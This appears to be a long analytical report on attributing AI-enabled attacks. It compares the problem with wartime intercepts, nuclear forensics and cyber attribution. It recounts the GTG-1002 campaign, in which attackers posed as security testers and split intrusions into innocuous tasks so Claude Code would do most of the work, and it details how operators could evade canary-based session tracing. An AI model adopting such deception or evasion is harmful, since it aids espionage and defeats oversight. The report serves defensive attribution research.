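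An AI system could cause a similar mistake. Suppose the neighbour's software labelled the fuel depot a missile launcher about to fire, and a commander trusted the label and approved the strike. An intercept of his approval would show that the strike was directed, but only the software's earlier message with the label would show that he thought he was preventing an attack.

### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a Buk surface-to-air missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight 17 (MH17) over eastern Ukraine, where pro-Russian separatists were fighting the Ukrainian army. All 298 people on board were killed. Ukraine's security service had been tapping the separatists' telephones and published some of the calls that day. A Dutch-led team of investigators from five countries later studied a much larger collection of calls.

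In calls on the morning of the launch, separatist commanders discussed a Buk that had arrived and where to take it. Less than an hour after the missile hit, one of them reported that they had already brought down a "Sushka", slang for a Sukhoi military jet. He would have had little reason to say this to a colleague if he knew that his side had just hit an airliner, so the call is good evidence of a mistake about the target.

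On 17 November 2022 the District Court of The Hague convicted three men, in their absence, of murder for their part in deploying the launcher, and acquitted a fourth. The judges accepted that the crew might have mistaken the airliner for a military aircraft, but held that this did not excuse the defendants.

Even with these recordings, the investigators could not establish who had told the crew to fire. In February 2023 they reported strong indications that President Vladimir Putin had decided to supply the missile system, but not enough evidence to prosecute anyone else, and they suspended the inquiry. The intercepts showed how the weapon got to the field because moving it had taken many telephone calls, but an officer standing beside the launcher could have given the order to fire without a telephone.

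### When the victim hears nothing

Operators can also give an AI system its orders without sending a transmission that could be intercepted. A technician can load a target list by cable before take-off, and the aircraft may need no further instructions. The later V2U drones had no modem, so Ukraine had no radio commands to intercept.

As an invented example, suppose commanders of piloted aircraft send the final order by radio in 80% of ordered strikes, and the victim intercepts and understands half of those orders. The victim would then hear nothing after 60% of ordered strikes and after every accident. If the victim initially put the probability of an order at 50%, hearing nothing would lower it to 38%. If commanders of an AI system used the radio in only 10% of ordered strikes, the victim would hear nothing after 95% of them, and the probability would fall only to 49%.

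Even if the order was delivered on a memory card, somebody chose the target, somebody else may have prepared the file, and they may have discussed it weeks earlier. The victim should search recordings from well before the attack, including any its analysts never translated. Finding nothing would be stronger evidence that the neighbour was not involved than radio silence on the night, but only if the victim had been intercepting most of the conversations between the neighbour's planners.

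A government that has intercepted an order may be unable to show it to anyone. SIDtoday's *Back in Time* (2006), an article in the NSA's internal newsletter, describes the consequences of playing the KAL 007 recording at the United Nations. Japan had made the clearer of the two available tapes, and playing it exposed Japan's secret cooperation with the NSA. The Soviet Union learned little new about American listening, but the Japanese service received new instructions that hampered it in later cases of this kind. The damage to the relationship lasted at least until the end of the Cold War. *American Cryptology Book IV*, the NSA history on which the article draws, describes the agency as wary of a White House that used intelligence to advance its foreign policy whatever the risk to security.

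In the depot case, an ally that had overheard the order might tell the victim's leaders but forbid them to publish it. The leaders would then know the strike was directed, but the neighbour could keep denying it to everyone else.

### A provider's view of GTG-1002

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent. The company investigated for ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, and published a post and a longer report on 13 November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) labels the attackers GTG-1002. They used Claude Code against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

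The attackers told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small jobs that each looked harmless. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign, such as whether to go ahead with a break-in or which data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours, and a person then spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the next step.

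A victim watching its own network would have seen software at work almost the whole time and might have wondered whether anyone was in charge. Anthropic could see that people had picked the targets and approved the break-ins, so if its account is right, people clearly directed the attack. In the Hugging Face case, nobody outside OpenAI had comparable evidence until the company gave others access to its files.

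Anthropic gave much less support for its claim about who these people were. In its post, it assessed "with high confidence" that they were a Chinese state-sponsored group, and in the longer report it stated this as fact. Neither document gives the reasons for this conclusion. Security researchers criticised the company for publishing so little evidence, especially for leaving out the internet addresses and file samples that would have let other defenders check their own systems.

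The criticism is fair, although Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the evidence. Publishing it could have shown the attackers what exposed them, or helped people identify the victims. There may also have been little distinctive software to publish, because the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. That reliance also removes one of the usual grounds for connecting an intrusion with a known group. Anthropic might have used sign-up details, connection records, the choice of targets or information from a government, and outsiders can't tell which. Without seeing the evidence, they can't give it a likelihood ratio. They can only ask how often Anthropic is right when it claims high confidence, and there is little public record of that.

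Anthropic also corrected its post the day after publishing it. It had written that the model made thousands of requests per second, when it meant thousands of requests, often several per second. The error matters because Anthropic cited the speed of the operation as proof that the model was working by itself, and an ordinary script could also make several requests per second. Anthropic's best evidence was the content of the requests, which it did not publish.

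Even a provider sees only part of an operation. Anthropic could not see any use the group made of other companies' models. Claude's account of the attacks was also not fully reliable, because it sometimes listed stolen credentials that did not work or described public information as a secret discovery. An investigator who accepted the agent's notes without checking them would overstate what the attackers had obtained.

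### Finding the right session

Anthropic found GTG-1002 by monitoring its own customers. A victim usually has to start from the attack, without knowing which of a provider's many sessions produced it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to link the attack to the session. Someone plants a canary, a piece of distinctive content, where the agent will read it, and the provider searches its logs for that content. This connects what the agent does, which the victim can see, to the account behind it, which only the provider can see. The provider also sees the text that reaches the model, but not what the agent does elsewhere.

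1. **Inject.** An authority acting for the victim, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, draws up a list of possible canaries. It secretly picks a few at random and works them into something the agent will read. If the agent answers messages, the authority can write to it. Otherwise it has to predict where the agent will go next and leave the canaries there, with a device that records when the agent reads them.
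2. **Request.** The authority sends the chosen canaries to each participating provider, along with a narrow time window around the moment of reading and the number of canaries that should count as a match.
3. **Search.** Each provider checks the text that its models received during that window, session by session.
4. **Return.** The provider produces a ranked list of matching sessions and their accounts. It can warn or suspend an account holder itself, or give the list to the authority for investigation.

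The search happens inside the provider, so the authority does not get to read unrelated customers' conversations.

The simplest canary is an exact string, which Chocron and colleagues call a *lexical* canary. For example, a support message might contain the reference code RMA-7T4Q19, which is unlikely to appear in anyone else's session. Any long passage that only this agent read during the window also works, so a victim may not need to plant anything. After the July intrusion, Hugging Face could have sent providers a few lines from private files that the agents had opened. OpenAI might well have found a match if it had searched its own test runs as well as its customers' sessions.

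An operator who expects such a search can have other software reword everything before the model reads it, which removes any exact string the search relies on. *Semantic* canaries are features of meaning, style or structure that should survive rewording, such as a caller's angry tone or the purpose and layout of a web page. A single feature like an angry tone is too common to identify an operator, so the authority chooses *k* features, and the provider reports a match if it finds at least *m* of them. In a simplified example where each feature occurs by chance in one session in five, independently of the others, at least four of five chosen features would occur together in only about 0.7% of sessions.

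The method can work even if the operator knows the full list of features, as long as it does not know which ones the authority picked. With a list of 30 features and a rule of 3 out of 5, the operator would have to remove 28 features from everything the agent reads to be certain of escaping. By the researchers' formula, removing 10 of the 30 would defeat the search 19% of the time, and removing 20 would defeat it 81% of the time. The researchers choose features that the agent needs for its work, such as signs of a victim's anger for a scam agent, so removing them should also make the agent worse at its job.

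### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the protocol on three kinds of simulated logs. For communication, they generated 200,000 short conversations with a small model and had another program rewrite some of the human messages to include canaries. For the web, they added canaries to pages from a public archive of websites. For cyber, they built an agent to attempt fifteen hacking challenges and planted canaries in the servers' replies to it.

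When nobody interfered, the provider's search recovered every exact code that the researchers had planted in the conversations and hacking challenges. The difficulty was getting a code to the model when other software processed the page on the way. With a filter that removed tracking data, 90% of the codes in file names reached the model, compared with 24% of those in a page's hidden metadata. The agent solved 46% of the challenges without a filter, 27% with this filter and 9% with one designed to look for the codes.

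The table gives results for semantic canaries, with five features planted in each session. In "reworded" sessions, the operator rephrased everything without knowing the list of features. In "targeted" sessions, the operator knew the list and rewrote every listed feature it found.

| Setting | Matches needed | Found, no evasion | Found, reworded | Found, targeted | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
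| Communication | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Cyber | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Targeted rewriting worked best on conversations, probably because a short message shows each feature in only one place, while a web page repeats its purpose in headings, menus and text. When the search used nine features per conversation instead of five, it still found 84.7% of the conversations after the rewriting. The rewriting also more than doubled the length of the messages and lost 28% of the names and 27% of the numbers, details a scammer would probably want to keep.

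An operator that knows the matching rule as well as the list could make its agent abandon any session that contains enough listed features to match. This prevents attribution, but at the stricter settings used in this test, the agent would also abandon 84.0% of ordinary conversations, 45.9% of web pages and 42.7% of hacking sessions. A scammer with thousands of victims could abandon a session and move on to the next victim, but an intelligence service that wants access to one particular network may have to choose between that access and its anonymity.

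These figures are somewhat uncertain. In the web and cyber tests, the marked sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, and the researchers did not check how much the extra length helped the detector. They measured the false-match rate in the cyber test on only 150 sessions. A real provider's traffic would also be more varied than fifteen hacking challenges or conversations written by one small model.

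Even a low false-match rate can produce many wrong matches. If 10,000 conversations were under way during the time window, a rate of 1.5% would produce about 150 wrong sessions alongside the right one. A stricter rule, 6 out of 9, cuts the rate to 0.20% and the wrong sessions to about 20, but finds only 79.0% of the marked conversations. Chocron and colleagues present the output as a list for people to review and warn that the threshold should suit the consequences of a false match. Twenty innocent names may be tolerable on a list that might lead to a customer's suspension, but clearly not on one that might lead to a military response.

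If the agent keeps reading, the authority could narrow the list by repeating the exercise with new canaries. At the 1.5% rate, about two of the 10,000 conversations would match twice by chance and probably none would match three times, while the right one would have about a 90% chance of matching all three times. These figures assume that the errors are independent, which they may not be, since a conversation that naturally contains many of the listed features would tend to match every time.

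A match leads to an account, which may not be the attacker's own, and to the session, which contains the instructions that the agent received through the model. The GTG-1002 case suggests that these instructions can establish whether a person directed the attack, even when that person's identity remains in doubt.

### An army with its own model

The protocol needs a provider that hosts the model, keeps logs, searches them honestly and does not warn the operator. Chocron and colleagues exclude agents whose models run entirely on the operator's own computers, as well as providers that collude with the operator. They argue that many attackers will keep using hosted models because those are the most capable and the easiest to use. They cite GTG-1002 and a lone operator who used Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to break into several Mexican government bodies.

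That argument is plausible for criminals and some spies. An army has stronger reasons to run its own model, because its weapons have to work when the enemy jams their links, and it would not want a foreign company to hold its target lists. The victim in the depot case could still show the aircraft a canary, such as a decoy vehicle with an unusual pattern on its roof. But only the neighbour's army would have the logs, so the victim would have to rely on the suspect to search them for the canary.

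Some armies may rent a commercial model instead. An honest provider in the army's own country might still be legally unable to answer an enemy's police, especially in a crisis. The victim would have a better chance of getting an answer if the provider were in an allied or neutral country. A model fingerprint could show which company to ask.

Even when an army runs its own model, a canary could help the victim check a transcript that the neighbour hands over. Suppose the victim had flashed the depot's perimeter lights in an irregular sequence on the night of the strike and kept this secret. Genuine footage from the aircraft's cameras should show the sequence, and a neighbour that had invented the footage would not know to include it. This would catch only a wholesale forgery, because a neighbour that kept the real footage and deleted the line containing the order would pass.

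An army that keeps its model on board the aircraft also gives the victim less radio traffic to intercept. If the model ran on a server in the neighbour's capital, the aircraft would have to send it pictures and receive instructions, and the victim could at least record the times of those messages. With the model on board and the targets loaded by cable, the aircraft could fly the whole mission without using its radio. The victim's best chance of hearing about an order would then be to have tapped a line on which the flight's planners discussed it.

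## Comparison with nuclear forensics

*Nuclear forensics* is the scientific analysis of nuclear material, devices and explosions to work out their origin and history. If police seized smuggled plutonium, or a nuclear bomb of unknown origin destroyed a city, investigators would face much the same questions as the victim of an AI attack. They would want to know whose material or weapon it was and whether the owner had meant it to end up there. Governments have spent decades building laboratories and sample archives for this work, which they hope will deter attacks as well as solve them.

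### What laboratories look for

*Isotopes* are atoms of the same element with different masses. About 0.7% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in a uranium bomb, and an enrichment plant raises that share. In plutonium, the mix of isotopes depends largely on the reactor that made it and how long the fuel stayed inside. Ordinary chemical processing barely changes these ratios, so a smuggler can't use it to disguise the material, although mixing two batches would make the ratios harder to interpret.

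Impurities are another clue to the origin of nuclear material. They come from the ore, the plant's chemicals and machinery, or metals the maker added on purpose. In a 2026 drill, for example, scientists found uranium silicide in aluminium with traces of titanium, which pointed to particular types of reactor fuel, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *What happened when a mock nuclear security crime met its match* (2026).

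The most useful clues differ from case to case. Chichester (2024), in *Nuclear Forensics*, describes an exercise in which laboratories from 19 countries and one multinational organisation compared two samples of uranium fuel pellets. The French atomic energy commission had made both from the same source materials but by two different physical processes. The samples could be distinguished by their impurities and physical features, but not by isotope measurements. In the exercise's fictional scenario, those differences would have let investigators identify the plant that made the pellets.

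Investigators can trace a measurement to a source only if they have something to compare it with. During the Cold War, American scientists mostly analysed explosions whose owner they already knew. Tracing material of unknown origin requires samples or data from many countries, according to *Nuclear Forensics*, a 2008 report by the American Physical Society and AAAS. *Restoring and Improving Nuclear Forensics to Support Attribution and Deterrence*, a 2021 report by the US National Academies, calls a complete worldwide collection "impossible and unnecessary", because scientists who understand how a production process marks its product can partly predict what an unsampled plant's material would look like. Even the American databases belong to several agencies, which do not share all of them.

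After a nuclear explosion, seismic stations around the world detect the shock within about ten minutes. Teams then collect fallout from the ground and the air, and laboratories measure the *fission products*, the lighter atoms that remain after uranium or plutonium atoms split. Their proportions vary with the fuel and with the energy of the neutrons that split it. Scientists can also compare the debris with records of past weapons tests.

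### A clock inside plutonium

Half of any quantity of plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 in 14.3 years. Purifying plutonium removes the americium, which then starts to build up again. The ratio of americium to plutonium-241 therefore shows how long ago somebody last purified the material.

Suppose the material contains $P_0$ atoms of plutonium-241 just after purification, and no americium. After $t$ years, with a half-life of $T$, $P_0 \times 2^{-t/T}$ plutonium atoms remain and the others have become americium. The ratio $R$ of americium to plutonium is

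$R = \frac{P_0 - P_0 \times 2^{-t/T}}{P_0 \times 2^{-t/T}} = 2^{t/T} - 1$

Solving for the age gives

$t = T \times \log_2(1 + R)$

If a laboratory measures a ratio of 0.10, the age is 14.3 × log₂(1.10) = 14.3 × 0.1375 ≈ 1.97 years, so someone purified the plutonium about two years before the measurement. This calculation ignores the decay of the americium, but americium-241 has a half-life of more than 400 years, so including that decay would add only about a day.

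Incomplete purification causes a larger error. If the plant had left enough americium to make the starting ratio 0.02, the true age would be 14.3 × log₂(1.10 ÷ 1.02), or about 19 months. Laboratories can check for this with a second clock, such as the slow decay of plutonium-239 into uranium-235. If both clocks give the same age, the purification was probably complete.

The age of plutonium, counted from its last purification, is most useful for ruling out suspects. If a country closed its only purification plant five years ago and has no secret one, it did not purify plutonium that is less than five years old.

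### Hours, weeks and months

An international working group of nuclear forensics specialists regularly sends identical samples to laboratories in different countries and compares their answers. The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, which helped run the eighth of these Collaborative Materials Exercises, reports that 27 laboratories took part (PNNL, 2026). They examined four materials containing uranium and reported after 24 hours, one week and two months. The exercise ended in May 2026.

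In the first 24 hours, Los Alamos examined the samples by microscopy and measured their density and radiation. It needed up to two months for the full analysis, which destroys part of the sample and produces the kind of evidence that would help prosecutors or establish where the material came from.

The organisers set these deadlines, so the results show what good laboratories can report by each one, though the laboratories may be able to work faster. The samples were also intact, and nobody had to collect them from radioactive ground.

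The American Physical Society and AAAS give a longer list of what investigators could expect to learn and when. They count the time to laboratory results on seized material from when a sample arrives.

| Time | Material seized intact | After an explosion |
|---|---|---|
| Within hours | Whether it is a medical or industrial source, reactor waste or material for a weapon | Whether the explosion was nuclear, and how powerful |
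| Within days | Uranium enrichment, contaminants, mix of plutonium isotopes | Whether the fuel was uranium or plutonium, its isotopes, and any match with known weapons tests |
| After a week or more, sometimes months | Stage of production, possible producer, age | Most probable design of the device, age and production history of the fuel |

The societies warned that political leaders would face days to months of uncertainty, and that scientists would have to revise some early findings. Delays in reaching the site or moving samples would lengthen the schedule.

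The National Academies' 2021 study, the public version of a restricted report, does not include a comparable timetable. It reports that American laboratories had become faster since 2010, partly by doing some tasks at the same time, but that funding cuts from 2017 put the gains at risk. A 2010 National Academies study had called the schedule for analysing an explosion longer than desired, even though laboratories in the exercises had advance notice and good data. The 2021 committee wanted some exercises to be held without notice.

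The committee also described an unresolved disagreement. Leaders would want the best available findings, even preliminary ones, for some quick decisions, while police and intelligence agencies insisted on established procedures because they exist to prevent errors. The National Academies advised telling leaders in advance how long a thorough analysis takes and starting with the tests most likely to affect a decision.

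The government in the depot case has only a few days, so on the timetable of nuclear forensics it would probably identify the material before it learned much about who had produced it. The analysis itself could be quicker for software, which requires no chemical separation, and a descent test that needs a few thousand prompts could probably run in an afternoon. The delay would come earlier, in recovering readable weights from a damaged aircraft.

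### Particles in Iran and uranium in Libya

In 2003 inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors nuclear programmes for the United Nations, wiped surfaces at Iranian sites and found particles of highly enriched uranium. Iran said it had not enriched uranium to that level. If it had, the particles would have been evidence of secret work towards a bomb.

Iran had claimed that it developed its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, by itself, but it now said that the particles had arrived on imported parts. The parts had come through the smuggling network of A.Q. Khan, a leading figure in Pakistan's enrichment programme. In 2005 Pakistan gave the IAEA centrifuge components to compare. The agency concluded that the results tended, on balance, to support Iran's explanation for most of the highly enriched particles, but it could not account for all of the contamination.

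Tracing the particles helped Iran on one point, although it had still hidden its purchases. The tracing took about two years and depended on reference samples from Pakistan, which had its own reasons to keep quiet. It did not show whether Pakistan's government had approved the sales. Khan said on television in 2004 that he had acted without authority, but later withdrew the statement.

Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003 and handed over its uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich. In early 2005, American newspapers reported that US officials were nearly certain the uranium had come from North Korea. Scientists had no North Korean hexafluoride to compare it with, so they had reached this conclusion partly by elimination, according to the reports.

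Identifying the source of nuclear material by elimination is only as reliable as the collection of samples used for comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that analysts give a 60% chance that the uranium came from a source they have samples of, 20% that it came from North Korea and 20% that it came from somewhere else they have never sampled. If the uranium matches none of their samples, North Korea's share rises to 50%. Analysts who forgot the other unsampled places would have put it at 100%. Hugging Face made a similar mistake in July 2026 when it named two kinds of model and the actual model was neither kind.

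Further reports in March 2005 said that North Korea had sold the uranium to Pakistan, and that Khan's network had passed it on to Libya, possibly without North Korea's knowledge. The White House denied that it had misled its allies by leaving out Pakistan's role. Even if the laboratories had identified the country of origin correctly, that did not establish who had supplied Libya.

### Making states answerable for their material

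Lieber and Press (2013) argue in *Why States Won't Give Nuclear Weapons to Terrorists* that a government could not use terrorists to bomb a city and avoid blame, because the victim would find the group and then its sponsor.

Leah (2013), in *Article Review 25*, reports that researchers had identified the attackers in 40–45% of the incidents of ordinary terrorism in a global database, and that the rate rose sharply with the number of deaths. Lieber and Press found that the rate reached 97% for attacks that killed ten or more people in the United States or on the territory of a major ally.

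They then argue that identifying the terrorist group would lead investigators to its sponsor. Few countries sponsor terrorists, few groups have several sponsors, and when they wrote, only one sponsor, Pakistan, had nuclear weapons or enough material to make them. A leader who understood this would expect devastating retaliation and would be as reluctant to give terrorists a bomb as to use one directly.

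This argument hardly depends on nuclear forensics. Police and intelligence work identifies the group, and most of the remaining attribution follows from how few candidates there are. The National Academies did not examine such work, but acknowledged that it may matter at least as much as the technical evidence for finding out who is responsible.

The victim doesn't need proof to retaliate, either. The Wilson Quarterly's *Who's Afraid of Nuclear Terrorism* quotes Lieber and Press asking whether "lingering doubts about sponsorship" would stop Israel from retaliating against Iran after a Hezbollah nuclear attack if Iran was suspected of supplying the bomb. They probably would not, but this willingness to act on suspicion also endangers states that are wrongly suspected.

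Leah found the argument convincing overall, but objected that it assumes the material came from a state and not from an individual such as Khan. Others worried about theft, since fear of retaliation does not prevent an attack with a bomb that nobody chose to hand over. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *New Study Downplays Threat of “Nuclear Handoff,” But Nuclear Terrorism Threat Remains* (2013) makes this point in its title. In *Deterring State Sponsorship of Nuclear Terrorism*, Levi separately considers how to discourage deliberate transfers and how to encourage states to guard their material better.

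The 97% figure may also be a poor guide. It measures how often investigators identified the attackers, not a hidden sponsor. Many terrorist groups want credit for their attacks, but a state that used terrorists to stay anonymous would choose a group that could keep quiet. Nobody can test the theory directly, because no state is known to have given terrorists a nuclear weapon, and states may have held back for other reasons, such as reluctance to lose control of something so valuable. The American Physical Society and AAAS thought forensics would do least to deter terrorists who planned to claim the attack anyway. They thought it might deter scientists who help for money, but could not say whether it would deter the middlemen.

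Leah quotes the political scientist Graham Allison, who asked whether leaders would guard their nuclear weapons better if they expected to be held responsible for them even after a theft. The equivalent for AI would be to hold an army responsible for whatever its systems do, whether or not anyone gave an order. The victim would then need to establish only who was running the system, which is often easier than establishing whether anyone ordered the action.

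A rule of retaliating equally for accidents and ordered strikes would weaken deterrence against ordering a strike. The threat of punishment discourages a government from ordering an attack only if the order makes punishment more likely. If the victim would retaliate with probability 0.9 after an ordered strike and 0.2 after an accident, an order adds 70 percentage points to the government's risk of retaliation. If the probability is 0.9 in both cases, the order adds nothing. The government would have a strong reason to prevent accidents, but once it had deployed an unreliable system and expected to be blamed regardless, it would have less reason to refrain from ordering a strike. A milder penalty for accidents, such as compensation, would keep some of both incentives, but the victim would again have to find out whether the strike was ordered.

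### Why model weights are harder to trace

| | Nuclear material | Model weights |
|---|---|---|
| Getting more of it | Needs a reactor or an enrichment plant | Copying a file costs almost nothing |
| Theft | Leaves the owner short | Leaves the original in place |
| Marks of its history | Each stage of processing can add some | Further training adds some, copying adds none |
| Age | Radioactive decay dates the last purification | No physical clock |
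| Reference samples | National collections, only partly shared | Open-weight models are public, private ones stay with their developers |

The most important difference is that a model's weights can be copied exactly. The two batches of French pellets were made from the same raw materials, but each process left marks that laboratories could find. Copies of a weights file are identical, so nothing in them can show whether an army downloaded, bought or stole them. If every number in the recovered weights agrees with a public model, the victim can identify the model with more certainty than any isotope measurement could give, but thousands of other people may hold the same file.

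The theft of model weights is also harder to notice than the theft of nuclear material. As far as anyone knows, states own nearly all the material that could make a bomb, and they and the IAEA keep accounts of much of it, so they may notice when some is missing. A thief who copies weights leaves the originals in place, so the developer would have to find the theft in its network logs.

A model has no equivalent of radioactive decay to date it by, but its knowledge can give a rough date. If a model recovered from an aircraft can describe events of June 2026, somebody trained it after they happened. This sets only an earliest date, since a developer can train a new model on old text. It also doesn't show when the army obtained its copy, although the manufacture dates of the aircraft's parts may help establish that.

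Private models have no equivalent of the nuclear archives, so in the July case no outsider could recognise OpenAI's unreleased model. For open-weight models, a public library such as Hugging Face serves much of the same purpose. Developers could close part of the gap without publishing their weights. The National Academies suggested query systems that would let people use classified databases without seeing their contents. Similarly, a laboratory could send a developer the recovered model's answers to a set of test questions and learn only whether they match.

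Armies would be the least likely to join, and their models matter most in the depot case. The American Physical Society and AAAS thought that some countries would probably refuse to join a nuclear database too, but that it would still be worth having because it could eliminate some sources. A collection of commercial and open models would similarly help the victim establish that an aircraft's software descended from none of them. That would point towards a secretly built model, which few states could produce.

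AI investigators could also copy the nuclear exercises. An organiser could send the same captured harness and weights to twenty laboratories, ask each to report after a day, a week and two months, and publish how many were wrong. Anthropic ran a small version of this when it gave four teams three days to find a model's hidden aim. A larger one would give governments a measured error rate for investigators working against a deadline, which they now lack.

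### From the source to the order

In both fields, tracing a weapon to its source does not show who, if anyone, ordered its use, even with perfect samples and a complete archive. If laboratories traced a bomb's plutonium to a particular plant, the isotopes would be the same whether the state that owned the plant had ordered the attack, a corrupt official had sold the material, or thieves had taken it. Chichester lists accidental detonations, and attempts by a state to blame terrorists for its own attack, among the events that nuclear forensics could help to clarify. Forensic analysis could show whose weapon had exploded, but an accidental launch and an ordered one would leave the same fallout.

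A state whose AI system carries out an attack has an additional excuse, because it can claim that the system started the attack itself. A government that admitted owning a nuclear bomb would still have to explain how the bomb reached its target, and if it said the bomb was stolen, police could look for the thief. In the depot case, the neighbour can admit everything about the aircraft and still claim that nobody ordered the attack.

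Security features on nuclear weapons connect ownership with authority. According to the American Physical Society and AAAS, most weapons have features that make them difficult to use without special knowledge. If an intact stolen weapon exploded, investigators would suspect that somebody who knew how to unlock it had helped.

An army could build a similar lock into its AI systems, so that an aircraft could release a weapon only after receiving a code from a named commander. A strike would then be evidence that somebody sent the code. Suppose the lock fails in 2% of the accidents that would otherwise end in an attack. If the victim already knew about the lock and had good reason to believe it worked, it should treat an accidental strike as fifty times less likely than it would be without the lock. An army that first mentioned the lock after an attack, and said that it had failed, would get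 little benefit from it.

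## Comparison with cyber attribution

Analysts have been tracing computer intrusions for decades, whereas no government has yet had to trace a nuclear attack by an unknown enemy. The *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*, compiled by the European research project EuRepoC, covers 3,416 incidents that began between 2000 and 2024. Such cases show what evidence has persuaded governments to blame another state, and how long that took. But the intruders were mostly people, and some of the best clues came from human habits that an AI agent doesn't have.

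### From a machine to a sponsor

*Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) divides attribution into three layers. On the technical layer, analysts establish how the intruders got in and what they did. On the operational layer, they combine those findings with other information, such as the political situation, to form competing hypotheses about the operation. On the strategic layer, they ask who was responsible and why. Uncertainty tends to grow at each step, because logs can show how somebody broke in but seldom why. Analysts can also start from the strategic layer, when secret intelligence leads them to look for traces that nobody had noticed.

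Before naming a sponsor, analysts usually identify a group. Intruders reuse servers, programs and methods, so an analyst can connect several break-ins without knowing who carried them out. TrendAI's *Threat Attribution Framework* describes how one security company tracks such clusters early on and gives them a final name only when the evidence supports it. A name like APT28 (for "advanced persistent threat") therefore labels a set of similar intrusions, though security companies don't always agree on which intrusions belong together. Linking the name to a government takes further evidence.

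In September 2018 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which lists five kinds of evidence:

- tradecraft, the intruders' habitual way of working
- infrastructure, the servers, domain names and networks they work through
- malware, the hostile programs they use
- intent, which analysts judge from the context, such as a dispute with the victim's government
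- outside sources, such as reports by security companies, journalists and academics

The guide ranks tradecraft first because habits are harder to change than tools. It says that there is no automatic method of attribution and that the work often takes weeks or months, although the agencies can sometimes name a culprit within hours.

Intelligence services can also draw on secret sources, including informants (C4ISRNET, *Why the government will publicly name the hackers who attack the US*, 2018). These sources made a large difference in the investigation of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into the Pentagon, NASA and American universities that came to light in 1998. The intruders' digital traces at first overwhelmed the FBI. In early 1999 a military task force added intercepted communications, informants and old aerial images of suspect buildings, which might show whether somebody had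 recently installed communications equipment. According to Rid and Buchanan, these sources made it possible to attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

### Evidence of a state's orders

Some of the strongest public cases depend on identifying a person. In June 2014 the security company CrowdStrike traced a group of intruders to a Chinese army unit through one careless man. Its researcher Nathaniel Hartley noticed the nickname "cpyy" in several coordinated break-ins, and registration records linked it to someone called Chen Ping. Chen had posted photographs online, some in a folder called "office". Military hats, equipment and buildings in the pictures led Hartley to the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486. Rid and Buchanan find this convincing but note that some leading security companies are more sceptical of research into online personas.

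American prosecutors have used the same kind of evidence. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts more than a dozen US indictments since 2014 that implicate China, Iran, Russia or North Korea, ten of them from 2018. In July 2018 prosecutors charged twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, over the theft of Democratic Party emails, and named their units. They alleged that on 15 June 2016 someone used a Moscow server managed by one of those units to search for several English phrases. The phrases appeared later that day in the first post by "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker.

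If these allegations are true, serving officers did the work on their unit's equipment, so an order from a superior is by far the most likely explanation. But an indictment is an accusation, and a court is unlikely to test the evidence against officers who stay in Russia.

Shared code is much weaker evidence that someone ordered an attack. Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, and Duqu, a spying program, shared key components that were not widely available. Researchers were reasonably certain that the same people had written both, but that doesn't identify who used Duqu against a particular victim or who had told them to. Some suppliers also provide the same software to several groups, as the security company FireEye found in 2013.

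States also use outside hackers as proxies. Canfil (2016), in *Honing Cyber Attribution*, argues that standard technical methods can wrongly point to a state sponsor, and that state sponsorship is likely under a narrower range of conditions than people generally think. Prejudice can also lead investigators to infer a sponsor without evidence. Rid and Buchanan imagine Saudi investigators who trace the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco to local Shia activists, and who might then assume that Iran gave the orders even if the evidence did not connect the activists to Tehran.

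Even when a state orders an intrusion, the intrusion can have results the state didn't intend. Rid and Buchanan point out that a small power cut could be a warning, a failed attempt at something bigger, or an accident during reconnaissance. In the terms used here, the break-in would be directed in all three cases, but the power cut might not be. This is as close as conventional cyber attribution usually comes to the problem in the depot case.

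### Olympic Destroyer and the planted clue

On 9 February 2018, as the Winter Olympics opened in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a destructive program knocked out the organisers' Wi-Fi and website. Security researchers, who named it Olympic Destroyer, soon reported similarities to North Korean, Chinese and Russian tools.

The North Korean clue looked the strongest. Microsoft's programming tools hide a record of their versions in each program they build. Researchers at the Russian company Kaspersky found that the record in this program exactly matched one from Lazarus, a group linked to North Korea, and matched nothing else in their collection. But they then found that the record listed tools from the 1990s, while the program contained code from a much later version, which showed that somebody had copied the record from a Lazarus program.

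The serious alternative explanation for the match was forgery, though the match seemed overwhelming because it could hardly have happened by chance. If, to use invented figures, Lazarus would leave such a record in 30% of its attacks and another attacker would copy it 5% of the time to frame North Korea, the likelihood ratio in favor of Lazarus is only 6, however rare the record is.

Evidence that was harder to fake pointed to Russia. Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, studied infected documents connected with the attack instead of the program's code. He traced them to a network of servers, and then to a domain name used in intrusions into American state election systems in 2016. In October 2020 US prosecutors charged six GRU officers over the Olympic attack and others.

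A planted clue can help the attacker even if it fools no intelligence service. The Cipher Brief, an American security publication, notes that false clues may be meant to undermine public confidence in an attribution and so weaken the political will to respond. An AI agent could make false clues harder to detect, for instance by checking a forged program for the kind of inconsistency that Kaspersky found. It would find it much harder to change a domain company's records from two years earlier.

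### Time to know and time to say

The table shows how long governments took to make a formal statement in five well-known cases. In most of them, officials had reached a view earlier and either said so less formally or told journalists.

| Attack | Began or came to light | Earlier sign of a view | Formal statement | Days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
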